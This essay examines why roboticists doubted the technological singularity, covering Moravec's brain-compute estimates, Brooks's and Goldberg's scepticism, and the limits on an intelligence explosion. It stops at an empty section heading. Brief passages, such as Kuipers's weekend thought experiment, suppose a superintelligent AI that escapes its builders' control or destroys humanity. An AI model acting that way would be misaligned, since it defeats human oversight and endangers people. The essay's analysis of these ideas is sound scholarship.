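# Why robotics researchers were slow to take the technological singularity seriously, and how expert attitudes to it have been studied

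## What the singularity claim says, and what it means to take it seriously

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point after which machine-driven progress becomes too fast for people to predict or control. The best-known route to it is an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which artificial intelligence (AI) designs better AI, which then designs even better AI. If nothing stopped the loop, it would end in superintelligence, an intellect that far outperforms humans in almost every domain. Mathematicians, science-fiction writers and inventors did most of the early thinking about the singularity. Robotics researchers have a reputation for ignoring or dismissing the idea, though few studies have checked whether they did so more than other experts.

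### From Good to Kurzweil

Alan Turing predicted in 1951 that thinking machines would surpass human powers and at some stage take control, according to an archived version of Wikipedia's *Technological singularity*. The statistician I. J. Good proposed the mechanism that later writers took up. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), he wrote that a good enough machine could design an even better one, that an "explosion" would follow, and that it might bring either a utopia or the end of the human race.

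Good's better-known version came six years later, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design a better one, and its successor could do the same. People would have nothing left to invent, provided that the first machine was docile enough to explain how to control it. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century. He also said that human survival depends on building the machine early, according to organism.earth's collection of his quotations.

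Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, used the word "singularity" for this prospect in a 1983 magazine piece. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) expected technology to produce greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He thought it might come through computers, large networks that "wake up", close links between people and machines, or biological improvement of the brain. He called the event a singularity because human models of the future stop working at that point. He considered physical extinction one possible outcome and thought others might be scarier.

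The popular version comes from the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who published *The Singularity Is Near* in 2005. Its first chapter, available from The Kurzweil Library as *The Six Epochs* (2005), bases the case mainly on growth curves. Kurzweil held that the rate of technological change doubles every decade. By that estimate, the twentieth century amounted to about 20 years of progress at the pace of the year 2000, and the twenty-first would bring about 20,000 years' worth. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), he keeps his dates of 2029 for human-level AI and about 2045 for the singularity, by which he means people merging with AI and multiplying the computing power of their brains millions of times.

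Eliezer Yudkowsky, in an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), pointed out that the strong forms of these three accounts contradict one another. For example, someone might forecast the year 2099 by extending Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. This would mean predicting what Vinge says nobody can predict, and assuming that progress keeps its old pace, whereas Good argues that it would jump.

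The mathematics differs too. Under exponential growth, a quantity doubles at fixed intervals and remains finite at every date, and Kurzweil says he uses "singularity" as a metaphor. A "speed explosion" is faster. Suppose that computers double in speed with every two years of research, and that human-level AIs running on those computers do the research. The first doubling takes two years, the second takes one because the researchers now think twice as fast, and the third takes six months. These times (2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + …) add up to four years, by which point speed has passed every finite bound. The philosopher David Chalmers discusses this case and grants that physics would halt the process somewhere. In *The Singularity* (2010), he uses "singularity" for Good's loop, with or without the infinities, whereas Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, reserves it for infinite change in finite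 time. A roboticist who calls the singularity nonsense could mean any of these.

### Four claims under one name

People who argue about the singularity often run four claims together:

- **Possibility:** machines can reach human-level intelligence.
- **Timing:** they will do so within decades.
- **Explosion:** human-level AI will lead quickly to superintelligence.
- **Catastrophe:** the result could be disastrous for humanity, up to extinction.

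Chalmers's argument shows that these claims are only loosely connected, since he defended possibility and explosion but doubted the timing that most enthusiasts had in mind. He reasons that AI at least as intelligent as an average human will be built, followed soon by AI more intelligent than any human, and soon after that by superintelligence, which he places at least as far above the cleverest human as that human is above a mouse. But he allows centuries for the first step and decades for each of the others, and he assumes that no disaster, ban or loss of interest intervenes. He wrote in 2010 that human-level AI within three decades would surprise him, though he gave it better than even odds by 2100.

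The objections differ from claim to claim. Chalmers uses brain emulation to argue that intelligent machines are possible. He reasons that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to simulate it closely, and that a close simulation would behave intelligently. The physicist Roger Penrose denies that any computer could simulate the brain that closely. The philosopher John Searle objects that such a system might lack a mind. Chalmers sets this objection aside because a machine with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not it understood anything.

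Thorstad (2022) argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that the explosion claim rests on scientifically implausible assumptions about growth. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes three versions of the claim. In a software explosion, better software alone drives the acceleration. The second type also needs better chip technology, and the third, a "full-stack" explosion, needs AI-driven improvements in chip production as well. Chip production has the longest delays because it requires building factories. A software explosion could happen entirely inside data centres. Automated factories need machines that handle physical materials, so a roboticist's expertise is much more relevant to the full-stack version.

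The catastrophe claim further assumes that great intelligence does not bring benevolence, as Müller (2020) spells out in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*. Someone who thinks reason leads to morality could accept the other three claims and still expect a good outcome.

Rodney Brooks, one of the world's most prominent roboticists, accepts that human-level AI is possible but very little else in the singularity claim. In *My IEEE Spectrum Columns and Articles*, his summary of a 2008 article describes people as machines, specifically robots. Ten years later, *Steps Toward Super Intelligence I, How We Got Here* leaned toward the view that engineers can build human-level intelligence, but left open that humans may not be clever enough to do it. Brooks expected it to take a hundred years or more, perhaps several hundred. *I, Rodney Brooks, am a robot* (2008) had already rejected a sudden take-off,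 arguing that powerful AI will not spring from a technological "big bang" and is evolving in symbiosis with people.

Brooks mostly mocks the people who predict catastrophe. He told the interviewer Martin Ford that he had no fear of superintelligence arriving soon, because nothing yet was anywhere near as good as an insect. This is a point about timing and gives no reason to think that a superintelligence would be safe once built, so his calm about catastrophe depends heavily on his predicted dates. He has kept to those dates, and in mid-2026, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he still expected no robot before 2050 to understand humans the way a six-year-old does.

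"Human-level" has no single meaning. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI with roughly human breadth of ability, though Hutter's definition also includes anything beyond that level. Brooks complains that a few small groups adopted the name to set themselves apart, even though most AI researchers since the field's founders had wanted human-level intelligence. Survey researchers often ask about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) instead, and its definition changes from one questionnaire to another. A strict definition says HLMI arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A weaker one requires only a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The strict definition includes all physical work, such as plumbing, so anyone who thinks robotic hands are harder to build than language ability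 will predict a later date for it.

### Ignoring, rejecting, and accepting without acting

A person can take the singularity seriously without believing in it. Müller argues that even people who think it very improbable should discuss an event with such large effects, because they may be wrong. By that standard, a researcher who studies the four claims and rejects three of them has still taken the idea seriously.

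Chalmers found mostly the latter in universities. He wrote in 2010 that one would expect philosophers, cognitive scientists and AI researchers to be very interested in the subject, but that they were not. Good's article had attracted little appreciation at the time, and later discussion took place on internet forums, in popular books and at workshops of the independent Singularity Institute. Chalmers guessed that the subject's speculative flavour put academics off, but silence is poor evidence of anyone's reasons. A roboticist who never mentioned the singularity may have thought it absurd, or likely, or a question for other fields. One has to search a profession's journals and conference programmes to show that it ignored an idea, and ask people to find out why.

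Rejection is easier to study because it leaves a record. Thorstad's paper and Brooks's more sarcastic essays both set out premises that a reader can check. Philosophical Disquisitions' *The singularity overview and framework* (2012) noted that some people met the idea with derision, which reveals their attitude but gives readers no argument to assess.

Kurzweil attributes expert rejection to what he calls "scientist's pessimism". He says researchers are so absorbed in the difficulties of a current problem that they overlook the better tools they will soon have. In his example, biochemists in 1990 had just spent a year transcribing one ten-thousandth of the human genome, and naturally thought the whole would take a century. The example supports his point, but he chose it, and there are forecasts that erred the other way, such as Good's that an ultraintelligent machine would arrive in the twentieth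 century. Only a broad comparison of forecasts with outcomes could establish that people close to a problem tend to predict solutions later than they arrive.

A researcher might also accept the claims and carry on as before. Vinge's essay contains a possible reason. He thought that progress would continue even if every government understood the threat and feared it, because the economic and military advantages are so strong that a ban would merely let someone else get there first. A reader persuaded of this could conclude that nothing he or she did would matter, though Vinge himself believed that people could still influence the starting conditions. A survey that asks only for a date can't detect this attitude, because that requires evidence of both what people expect and what they work on, pay for or sign.

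### Where robotics ends and AI begins

Müller distinguishes AI, which can be entirely software, from robots, which are physical machines that sense their surroundings and exert force on them. By this definition, an autonomous car is a robot. Some robots use no AI. The typical industrial robot, for example, follows a fixed script with minimal sensing and no learning. A roboticist, then, is a researcher who builds or studies robots, and many AI researchers never work with them.

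Roboticists and AI researchers have their own institutions. Roboticists have the Robotics and Automation Society of the IEEE, the large engineering association, and meet at conferences such as ICRA and IROS. AI researchers have the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence and the big machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. The Conference on Robot Learning, which began in 2017, attracts researchers from both fields.

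Roboticists also spend much of their time on motors, sensors and parts that break, while an AI researcher can run thousands of trials on a computer. Brooks adds that symbolic programs and neural networks have usually had a person somewhere in the process to sort out ambiguities and recover from errors, so they could get by with far less reliability than an autonomous machine needs. These differences could plausibly make roboticists slower to believe in rapid progress, but that is a hypothesis that still has to be checked against what they actually believe.

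Brooks belongs to both professions. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) recalls becoming a graduate student in AI in January 1976. The next year he joined a group at Stanford's AI laboratory that worked on robot hands and eyes. He directed MIT's AI Lab from 1997 to 2003 and then its successor, the Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, until 2007. He also started companies including iRobot, Rethink Robotics and Robust.AI (Wladawsky-Berger, 2025).

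Brooks also regards robotics as a way of doing AI. He counts four main approaches to AI since the 1950s. Two are kinds of robotics, and he traces one of these to his own paper on a layered control system for a mobile robot. A survey might classify him as a roboticist if it sorts people by conference, or as an AI researcher if it sorts them by field of training. Such choices can change any comparison between the two groups.

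### A premise to test

We can't establish that roboticists are more sceptical of the singularity than other experts by citing a few famous names, and some famous roboticists are counterexamples. Chalmers's short list of academics who had discussed the subject includes Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, whose 1988 book *Mind Children* described robots evolving into new artificial species from around 2030 to 2040.

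There are several kinds of evidence, and none is sufficient alone. Magazines have collected the opinions of prominent people, but editors choose whom to include. IEEE Spectrum did this in its June 2008 special report, which *Waiting for the Rapture* (Zorpette, 2008) introduced. Professional panels and signed statements show what people will endorse publicly. Surveys can compare roboticists with others directly if they record each person's field and ask everyone the same question. They are open to selection bias, which arises when the people who answer differ from the group they represent, and to framing effects, in which a change of wording alone changes the answers. Interviews can reveal why people hold their views, but usually cover only a few people. Dated forecasts can be checked against events. Brooks has publicly graded his 2018 predictions every year, which tests his own sense of pace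 but doesn't show how many roboticists share it.

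## The technical arguments among roboticists, for and against

Hans Moravec, the Carnegie Mellon roboticist who wrote *Mind Children*, made the most detailed case for human-level machines from within robotics. In the early 1970s he tried to get a computer at Stanford to judge distances from pairs of images and found it hopelessly slow. He concluded that a lack of computing power was holding back the whole field, and spent three decades working out how much power a machine would need to match a person.

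### Moravec's estimate

He began with the retina because biologists understand it fairly well and he had long experience with robot vision programs that did similar work. The retina's circuitry detects edges and movement in about a million small regions of an image, and checks each region about ten times a second, for a total of about 10 million detections per second. Efficient software needs at least 100 instructions for each detection, so a computer would have to run at 1,000 million instructions per second (1,000 MIPS) to match the retina.

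Moravec then scaled up from the retina to the brain. In Scientific American's *Rise of the Robots*, he put the retina's processing circuitry at 0.02 grams and the whole brain at 1,500 grams, which is 75,000 times as heavy. Multiplying the retina's 1,000 MIPS by 75,000 gives 75 million MIPS, which he rounded up to 100 million MIPS, or 100 trillion instructions per second.

A home computer ran at about 10,000 MIPS when Moravec wrote this in 2008, so it had to become 10,000 times more powerful. That increase takes slightly more than thirteen doublings, or 20 years if computing power at a given price doubles every 18 months and 27 years if it doubles every two years. Moravec allowed 20 or 30 years for the hardware and expected freely moving robots with human intellectual abilities by 2040. He was sure that such robots would later outperform people at everything, and thought that robot scientists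 would make most of the discoveries known to science in 2050.

The estimate grew a hundredfold after his first attempt, as Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recounts:

| Period | Method | Operations per second | When he expected the hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | Switching operations in the brain | 1 trillion | In about ten years, with an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme |
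| Mid-1980s | Retina, scaled up by number of neurons | 10 trillion | In a $10,000 computer by about 2020 or 2030 |
| 1990s | Retina, scaled up by volume | 100 trillion | In a $1,000 computer by about 2030 |

The last tenfold rise came from switching to scaling by volume, which Moravec did because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. But it isn't obvious that a larger neuron does proportionally more computing. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, gives the retina 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion. Scaling by neuron count instead would bring the total back down to 1 trillion. Still, with exponential growth, even a hundredfold error in the estimate moves the forecast date by fewer than seven doublings, or about 10 to 13 years.

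Moravec also used chess to check his estimate of the brain's computing power. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had special chips that did the work of a general-purpose computer running at 3 million MIPS. This is about a thirtieth of Moravec's figure for the brain, and he found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. Moravec cited no measurement of that fraction, so the agreement adds little support for his estimate.

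### What he assumed about software

A computer as powerful as a brain would still need the right programs. Moravec argued that AI had tended to improve as fast as its researchers got better hardware. Vision programs could track a white line at 1 MIPS, follow patches of grey in a complicated image at 10 MIPS, and follow a road at 100 MIPS. He expected the pattern to continue, with learning programs replacing hand-written ones because big programs have too many settings for people to adjust.

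Moravec used the same idea to explain why AI had disappointed people for so long. Computers became 100,000 times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, but AI laboratories bought cheaper machines instead of faster ones, and their programs stayed at about 1 MIPS. He considered this barely enough for an insect. If he was right, thirty years of poor results showed only the limits of such weak computers.

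His adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, thought instead that existing computers were powerful enough and that the field lacked theoretical breakthroughs. Moravec (1978), in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, replied by comparing computing power to engine power. Designing an aeroplane with a weak engine is very difficult, but with enough power even a roof shingle will fly, and engineers can refine the aerodynamics afterwards.

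Moravec's figure is for efficient programs that do the same job as groups of about a thousand neurons, not for simulations of individual neurons, so one of Brooks's objections does not apply to his estimate. Brooks (2017) pointed out that biologists had known the complete wiring of a worm with 302 neurons for about thirty years, and that a project to simulate the worm was still less than half finished. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to reach human-level AI by copying a brain cell by cell, but Moravec needed only programs that produce similar behaviour.

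Moravec assumed that minds arise entirely from physical processes and that computers can simulate those processes. He said it would count against him if robots still lacked some human or animal skill after their computers had matched the whole brain. Such evidence has begun to appear. Gwern (2026), in *30 Questions for Hans Moravec*, calls his 1988 hardware forecast remarkably accurate, yet robots are still clumsy. Their clumsiness could equally be due to a shortage of training data or a missing principle, so this doesn't refute him.

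Another difficulty is that Moravec estimated the computing power needed to run a mind, not to train one. Developers of modern AI often use enormous amounts of computing to train a model that then needs fairly little to run, a point raised in one of the questions on Gwern's page. Moravec had partly foreseen this. He imagined factories using computers perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as a robot's own to train software, then copying the results into every robot. But his dates depend on when a cheap computer could run the finished mind, so they are little help in predicting when anyone could afford to train it.

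### A weekend at electronic speed

Benjamin Kuipers, who works on AI and robotics, worried about what would happen after the first human-level AI was built. In *What about the Singularity?* (2006), he imagines that his laboratory finishes one at noon on a Friday and that everyone goes off to celebrate without shutting down the computers. He says electronics is six to eight orders of magnitude faster than the brain, so he supposes that the AI thinks a million times as fast as a person. By noon on Monday, three days later, it has had the equivalent of three million days to itself, or more than 8,200 years.

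In that time the machine might create a community of similar minds and reach a point that people can't imagine. It might destroy humanity, on purpose or by accident, or simply leave. Kuipers wrote that the possibility scared the daylights out of him on some days, but that he didn't worry much because the machine would more than likely go insane from boredom. This isn't very reassuring, since it assumes the machine would have a human need for company and variety, and he then supposed that it found ways to amuse itself.

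The weakest part of the story is the millionfold speedup. Kuipers based it on the speed of electronic components, but the brain makes up for its slow neurons by using billions of them at once. He acknowledged this and replied that the internet wasn't much less parallel. By Moravec's estimate, though, a human-level mind needs 100 million MIPS to run at human speed, and running it a million times faster takes a million times as much computing power. That would require another 20 doublings, or 30 to 40 years at the rates used above, so the first human-level AI would probably think at closer to human speed.

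Part of Kuipers's worry holds up because of how models are now trained. A laboratory that has just trained a large model has far more hardware than it needs to run one copy, so it could run a great many copies at once, even if none of them ran especially fast.

Kuipers ended with Arthur C. Clarke's remark that a sufficiently advanced technology is indistinguishable from magic, and said this was what made the singularity scary. Brooks quoted the same remark but argued that if nobody can say what a future AI would be unable to do, no evidence could count against claims about it, and believing them is a matter of faith. He is right that our being unable to imagine an AI's limits is not evidence that it has none. But his objection doesn't apply to Kuipers's calculation, which uses a specific speed and time that anyone can dispute.

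### Moravec's paradox

Most sceptical roboticists, including Brooks, accept that human-level machines are possible in principle. They disagree with Moravec about how hard the remaining problems are, and their first piece of evidence is one he helped make famous.

Moravec's paradox is the observation that perception and movement, which people find easy, are harder for machines than reasoning that people find difficult. Moravec had noticed it by 1978. By then, MIT's Mathlab program was better in many ways at algebra and calculus than most people trained in them, while programs for vision, hearing and common sense had been the biggest disappointments. Moravec estimated that the human visual system was 1.6 million times as fast as a PDP-10, the standard AI computer of the day. The PDP-10 took at least 160 seconds to apply one simple operation to a million-pixel image, and he estimated that the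 visual system performs 10,000 such operations every second.

He attributed this to evolution. Human ancestors survived by finding food and escaping predators, so hundreds of millions of years of natural selection refined their ability to recognise things and find their way around. Arithmetic had no effect on survival. In the Scientific American article, he wrote that people use hundreds of billions of neurons and take minutes to do a sum that a few hundred neurons, properly arranged, could do in milliseconds.

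Moravec pictured human abilities as a landscape that computers are slowly flooding. Arithmetic and memorisation are in the lowlands, theorem proving and chess in the foothills, and hand-eye coordination, locomotion and social interaction on the peaks. In 1998 he thought the water had reached the foothills and would cover the peaks within fifty years.

Brooks thinks the remaining problems are harder than that. In a 2008 essay in IEEE Spectrum, he listed four children's abilities that any true AGI must have: a two-year-old's object recognition, a four-year-old's language, a six-year-old's dexterity and an eight-year-old's understanding of other people. He guessed that building a machine with all four could take 10 years or 100, and that researchers might need a new conceptual framework first.

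The paradox can't settle this disagreement, because it predicts the order in which machines will acquire abilities but not when. Language also turned out to be separable from the rest of Brooks's list, since software without a body learned to use it fluently while robots still couldn't button a shirt.

### From demonstrations to dependable machines

Brooks also complains that people infer too much from a successful demonstration. If someone says that a photograph shows people playing Frisbee in a park, we can assume they also know roughly how far a Frisbee flies and whether a baby could play. In 2017 a program could label the photograph correctly but not answer either question. Brooks said that people who assumed it could were confusing performance with competence. Question-answering models have made the Frisbee example obsolete, but the warning still applies to robots. Someone who watches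 a video of a robot folding one towel learns very little about how well it would handle a fitted sheet.

Moravec, who had tried to sell robots himself, would have agreed about the gap. The Scientific American article describes customers who rejected machines that had worked perfectly for a month and then got stuck in a corner, ran over an employee's foot or fell down the stairs. Buyers tolerated faults only after about six months without one. Some robots had run for years without failing, but only on prepared routes. Engineers had achieved this by repeatedly fixing the most common remaining fault.

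This takes so long because small error rates add up over many steps. A robot that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, and can't recover from a mistake, will finish a 100-step job only about 37 per cent of the time. To finish 99 out of 100 such jobs, it can fail at only about one step in 10,000.

Driving is Brooks's favourite example. In 1987, Ernst Dickmanns's team in Munich had a van drive itself along 20 kilometres of public motorway. Brooks wrote in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* (2026) that Waymo, the leading American robotaxi company, had a licence for about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco, a tiny fraction of the cars in the city. Remote staff still help when a vehicle's software is uncertain. Brooks describes a power cut in December 2025 when so many Waymo cars requested help at dark traffic lights that the replies came late and some junctions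 jammed.

A failure can also do more harm when a robot is heavy. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Brooks explains that a robot twice as tall, with the same proportions, has eight times the mass and needs eight times the energy to keep its balance. If it falls, some of that energy goes into whatever its legs hit. He advises people to stay at least three metres from a full-sized walking robot.

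This is good evidence that robots will spread slowly, but weaker evidence about AI in general, because a program that writes bad code can run its tests, find the error and try again without hurting anyone. When Brooks first tried to get programming help from ChatGPT, it gave him library functions that didn't exist, but in January 2026 he reported that coding assistants had made real progress over about a year.

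### The robot data gap

Language models learned from text that was already on the internet. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, argues that robots have nothing comparable. In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”* (2025), he reports that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the material used to train a large vision-language model. A robot needs video matched with the exact commands that moved its motors, and the largest such collection reported amounted to about one year.

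Goldberg considers several ways to close the gap:

- **Remote control.** A person guides a robot through a task, such as folding a towel, over and over again. This produces the right kind of data, but slowly.
- **Simulation.** This works well for flying, walking and even backflips. It is unreliable for handling objects, because friction and slight bending are hard to measure and model, and an error of less than a millimetre can decide whether a robot carries a glass of water or drops it.
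- **Online video.** YouTube holds about 35,000 years of it, much of it showing people using their hands. But nobody can yet recover three-dimensional finger movements from flat images precisely enough.
- **Working robots.** Companies can sell robots that do one job well and save what they record. Ambi Robotics, which Goldberg co-founded, collected 22 years of data in four years by sorting more than 100 million packages.

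He prefers the last of these. To make such robots reliable enough to sell, he would combine machine learning with what he calls "good old-fashioned engineering", methods based on geometry and physics that engineers can test piece by piece. He has a commercial interest in this answer and says so openly.

Goldberg notes that at a rate of one year of data per year, a general-purpose robot would be 100,000 years away. This is a poor forecast because collection can speed up. A fleet of 10,000 robots recording day and night would gather 100,000 years of data in ten years. But the data would have to be varied, and most industrial robots repeat the same few movements. A million hours of spot-welding wouldn't teach a robot to cook. The figure also assumes that a robot needs about as much data as a language model, when it might need much less or much more. Goldberg accepts that learning from huge datasets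 will eventually produce general-purpose robots, but doubts that it will happen soon. He was still making this case in January 2026, in *Robotics, Art, and the 100,000-Year Data Gap* (Goldberg and Euchner, 2026).

Brooks thinks the kind of data matters more than the quantity. He describes an experiment from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in which a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. With her fingertips anaesthetised, she fumbles repeatedly and takes four times as long, though she can still see and feel the forces in her muscles. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors in its hairless skin, about 1,000 of them at the tip of each finger. Tesla and Figure, two companies that build humanoid robots, were planning to teach their robots dexterity mainly from videos of people at work, which don't record what their hands feel.

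Brooks adds that the great successes of machine learning relied on people designing how the input is processed. Speech recognisers receive sound that engineers have already cut into short frames and split into frequency bands, image recognisers have a structure borrowed from animal visual systems, and language models receive text divided into common pieces of words. People had developed ways to store and transmit speech, pictures and writing long before training networks on them, but nobody has done the same for touch. More tentatively, and with some support from touch research, Brooks also suspects that robots are learning the wrong thing. Most projects train a robot to go straight from what it senses to what it does next, whereas people seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it.

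One reader of the essay objected that enough video might make up for missing touch, just as language models mastered language without experience of the things that words refer to, which sceptics had said was impossible. Brooks concedes in the essay that these models work without the grounding in the world that everyone had expected them to need, and that this made his head spin. But the analogy is imperfect, because a language model learns from text to produce text, while a robot trained on video has to produce forces, which video doesn't record. The robot would have to infer them from how objects move and bend, and experiments will have to show whether it can do so precisely enough.

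Roboticists disagree about large-scale learning, and Goldberg's and Brooks's doubts about it do not represent the whole profession. ICRA, the field's largest conference, closed in May 2025 with a formal debate on whether data will solve robotics. *Data will solve robotics and automation* (Amato, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2025) reports on that debate. MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics* describes a community that shares a goal but is divided over how to reach it.

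### Bodies and childhoods

Some roboticists suspect that a mind needs a body. Alan Winfield, a professor of robotics at UWE Bristol, made this one of his main points against Kurzweil in Robohub's *Why robots will not be smarter than humans by 2029* (2014). He argued that intelligence is embodied, so engineers have to design a robot's body and software together, and that no existing engineering method told them how. He also objected to treating intelligence as a single quantity, because people have logical, emotional and social intelligence and need all of them.

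Winfield argued that a machine as clever as an adult would have to develop as children do, partly through processes that unfold automatically and partly through years of care and teaching. He wrote that even if someone had already built a robot with the potential for adult intelligence in 2014, it might not have had time to develop it by 2029.

Moravec had answered this sixteen years earlier. Each animal has to learn for itself, but a robot's learning can be copied, so only one robot has to be raised. At Kuipers's millionfold speed, a twenty-year upbringing could take about ten and a half minutes. But the robot would have to grow up in a simulation, because real objects don't move any faster for a machine that thinks quickly. To speed up learning that requires handling real objects, the robots would have to divide the work among many bodies.

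Language models are the best evidence against the claim that all intelligence requires a body, because they write, program, reason and do mathematics without one. If a body is necessary only for dexterity and physical common sense, Winfield can still be right about robots, but his argument doesn't apply to machines that do purely intellectual work. Gwern asks whether Moravec ever thought a body was necessary for human-level intelligence, or only that robotics was the practical way to achieve it.

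In 2014 he was right to call the ability to apply learning to completely different problems an elusive goal, but today's models have a good deal of it. He also said that relying on Moore's law was like thinking that a cathedral needs only a load of marble, when it also needs a design and people who know how to build it. This is a fair criticism of anyone who forecasts AI from hardware alone. Moravec would reply that plentiful computing power lets researchers try many designs and keep the ones that work, and the history of language models mostly supports that view.

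### When exponential trends stop

Moravec and Kurzweil both relied on computers continuing to improve exponentially. Brooks gives three reasons why such a trend can fail: it reaches a physical limit, customers stop wanting more, or it was never exponential.

His example of satisfied customers is the iPod. The storage in a model that sold for about $400 doubled every year, from 10 gigabytes in 2003 to 160 in 2007. Ten more doublings would have brought it to about 160,000 gigabytes by 2017, but the best iPhone that year had 256. Once a device could hold anyone's entire music collection, hardly anybody would pay for more storage.

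Brooks puts AI in the last category. Deep learning, the method behind most recent AI, took thirty years to develop and then improved results very suddenly. He considers this an isolated event. More such events may come, but no law determines how often. Goldberg made a similar complaint about the pace of progress in a review of three books for *Nature*. In the opening, reprinted in *Countering singularity sensationalism* (Siegel, 2015), he acknowledged surprising advances in deep learning and robot sensing, but wrote that progress was "not nearly as steady as some claim".

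This argument is strongest for machinery. Moore's law worked because a computer only has to distinguish a one from a zero, which it can do with half as many electrons, then half as many again, until quantum effects interfere. A robot arm, by contrast, has to lift a real weight. Wladawsky-Berger reports Brooks's guess that today's machines may be about four times as large as they need to be, so shrinking them might eventually make them four times cheaper. A factor of four is only two doublings, compared with the thirteen that Moravec expected from computers after 2008.

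Moravec had heard warnings about physical limits before. In the mid-1970s, when the smallest features on a chip were about 3 micrometres across, experienced engineers published many articles explaining why progress would soon end. The problems they listed, such as heat and stray impurity atoms, were real, but other engineers solved them, often with methods that had existed in laboratories for years. The same thing was happening in 1996, as features approached 0.1 micrometres. Moravec concluded that engineers with enough money would find solutions.

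The trend's survival so far doesn't guarantee that it will continue, and by 2017 Brooks could point out that the doubling time had stretched from one year to more than two. But Moravec's argument requires the trend to last only until computers reach his estimate of the brain's computing power, which was a fairly modest number of doublings away. Brooks's arguments about exponentials are stronger against Kurzweil, who needs growth to continue for much longer.

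### Would slow robots hold back a software explosion?

Most of the sceptics' arguments are about hands, touch, safety and reliability in the physical world. But an intelligence explosion requires machines that can do AI research, which mostly means reading, having ideas, writing code, running it on other computers and interpreting the results, none of which requires dexterity.

Moravec described the beginnings of such a loop in 1978. Faster computers would allow better programming tools and mathematical software, which researchers would use to make advances that further improved the tools. He expected the early versions to be "inefficient kludges busily contributing to their own improvement". His paradox even suggests that this would happen before robots became competent, because formal reasoning is easier for computers than hand-eye coordination. Roboticists could therefore expect slow progress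 in the laboratory whether or not a software explosion was coming.

Brooks addressed software directly in 2017. He wrote that no program could understand a single page of code as well as a student who had been learning to program for a month, so AI was a long way from writing better AI. Understanding code was the right ability to examine, but AI systems have since passed that test easily. This doesn't prove that they can choose good research problems or run a whole laboratory, but it removes this reason for dismissing the idea that AI could write better AI.

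Brooks also argues from history. He wrote in 2026 that new research ideas take ten to twenty years to reach a solid demonstration, and some take much longer. Researchers published the first mathematical model of a neuron in 1943, but deep networks did not take over image recognition until 2012. Even software usually takes 20 years or more to spread, and technologies that reshaped the world's economy took over 50. When a reader asked whether these cycles were getting shorter, he called that idea the "this time is different" mistake.

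The history is good evidence about research done by people, but in an intelligence explosion people would no longer be doing the research, so Brooks is assuming the point in dispute. He could answer that computers, the internet and many other tools have made researchers faster, and that major ideas still took decades. Believers in an explosion have to explain why an AI that does research would be more than another such tool. They usually answer that earlier tools helped with only parts of the work, so people still limited its pace, and that an AI doing all of it would remove that limit.

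Even a machine that could improve itself would have to wait for new computers. Brooks noted in January 2026 that training a leading language model costs billions of dollars and requires data centres full of the most expensive chips, along with major new sources of electricity. Jeff Hawkins, a computer entrepreneur rather than a roboticist, argued more generally in IEEE Spectrum in 2008 that exponential growth consumes exponentially growing amounts of matter, energy and time, which are always limited.

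Experiments are probably the tightest physical limit. Suppose a tenth of a research project's time is spent waiting for experiments to finish, and an AI does everything else instantly. The project then takes a tenth as long, and greater intelligence can't shorten it further unless the experiments change. If waiting takes up half the time, the project can only double in speed. Kuipers's imaginary AI would have more than 8,200 years to think over its weekend, but only 72 hours to run anything on the laboratory's machines.

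The best reply is that a clever researcher can learn more from a small experiment than a careless one learns from a big one, and can find training methods that need less computing. The brain shows that there is much room for improvement, since a child learns to speak without reading for 100,000 years. Moravec argued that anything evolution has produced can't be impossibly difficult to design. Brooks agrees that the cost of training creates a strong financial incentive to replace today's artificial neurons, network structures and learning methods. He expects many interesting attempts but no clear winner by 2036, a forecast again based on watching human researchers.

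If software improvements ran out, further growth would require a full-stack explosion, with more chips and more power stations. Factories, however, are slow to change. Brooks found that even new ones run on controllers that imitate the electrical relays of the 1960s. Changing a production line takes weeks of consultants' time, and then teams of people have to rewire the equipment. One major manufacturer of these controllers told him it aimed for three software upgrades every twenty years. AI could direct human workers instead of waiting for robots, but construction could then go only as fast as people can work.

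Slow progress with robot bodies is therefore strong evidence against a rapid transformation of the physical world, but much weaker evidence against an intelligence explosion that starts inside data centres. Its size would depend on how much better software could get on existing chips, and experience with robots is little evidence of that. An intelligence explosion could also speed up robotics. A better learning algorithm might need far less than Goldberg's 100,000 years of data, but it would still need measurements of friction and touch that nobody has collected.

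## Reputation, funding and the division of labour

Many roboticists never published anything about the singularity. Their silence would be some evidence against the idea if they had examined it and found it weak. But we can infer very little about what they believed if they kept quiet to protect their reputations and grants, or because they thought the question was somebody else's job.

The clearest way to test whether concern for their reputation kept researchers quiet about the singularity would be to question the same researchers publicly and then anonymously, and see whether their answers differed. The existing evidence is much rougher, and consists mainly of one journalist's failed interviews, a religion scholar's visit to a robotics laboratory, and the history of research funding.

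### The robot takeover interviews

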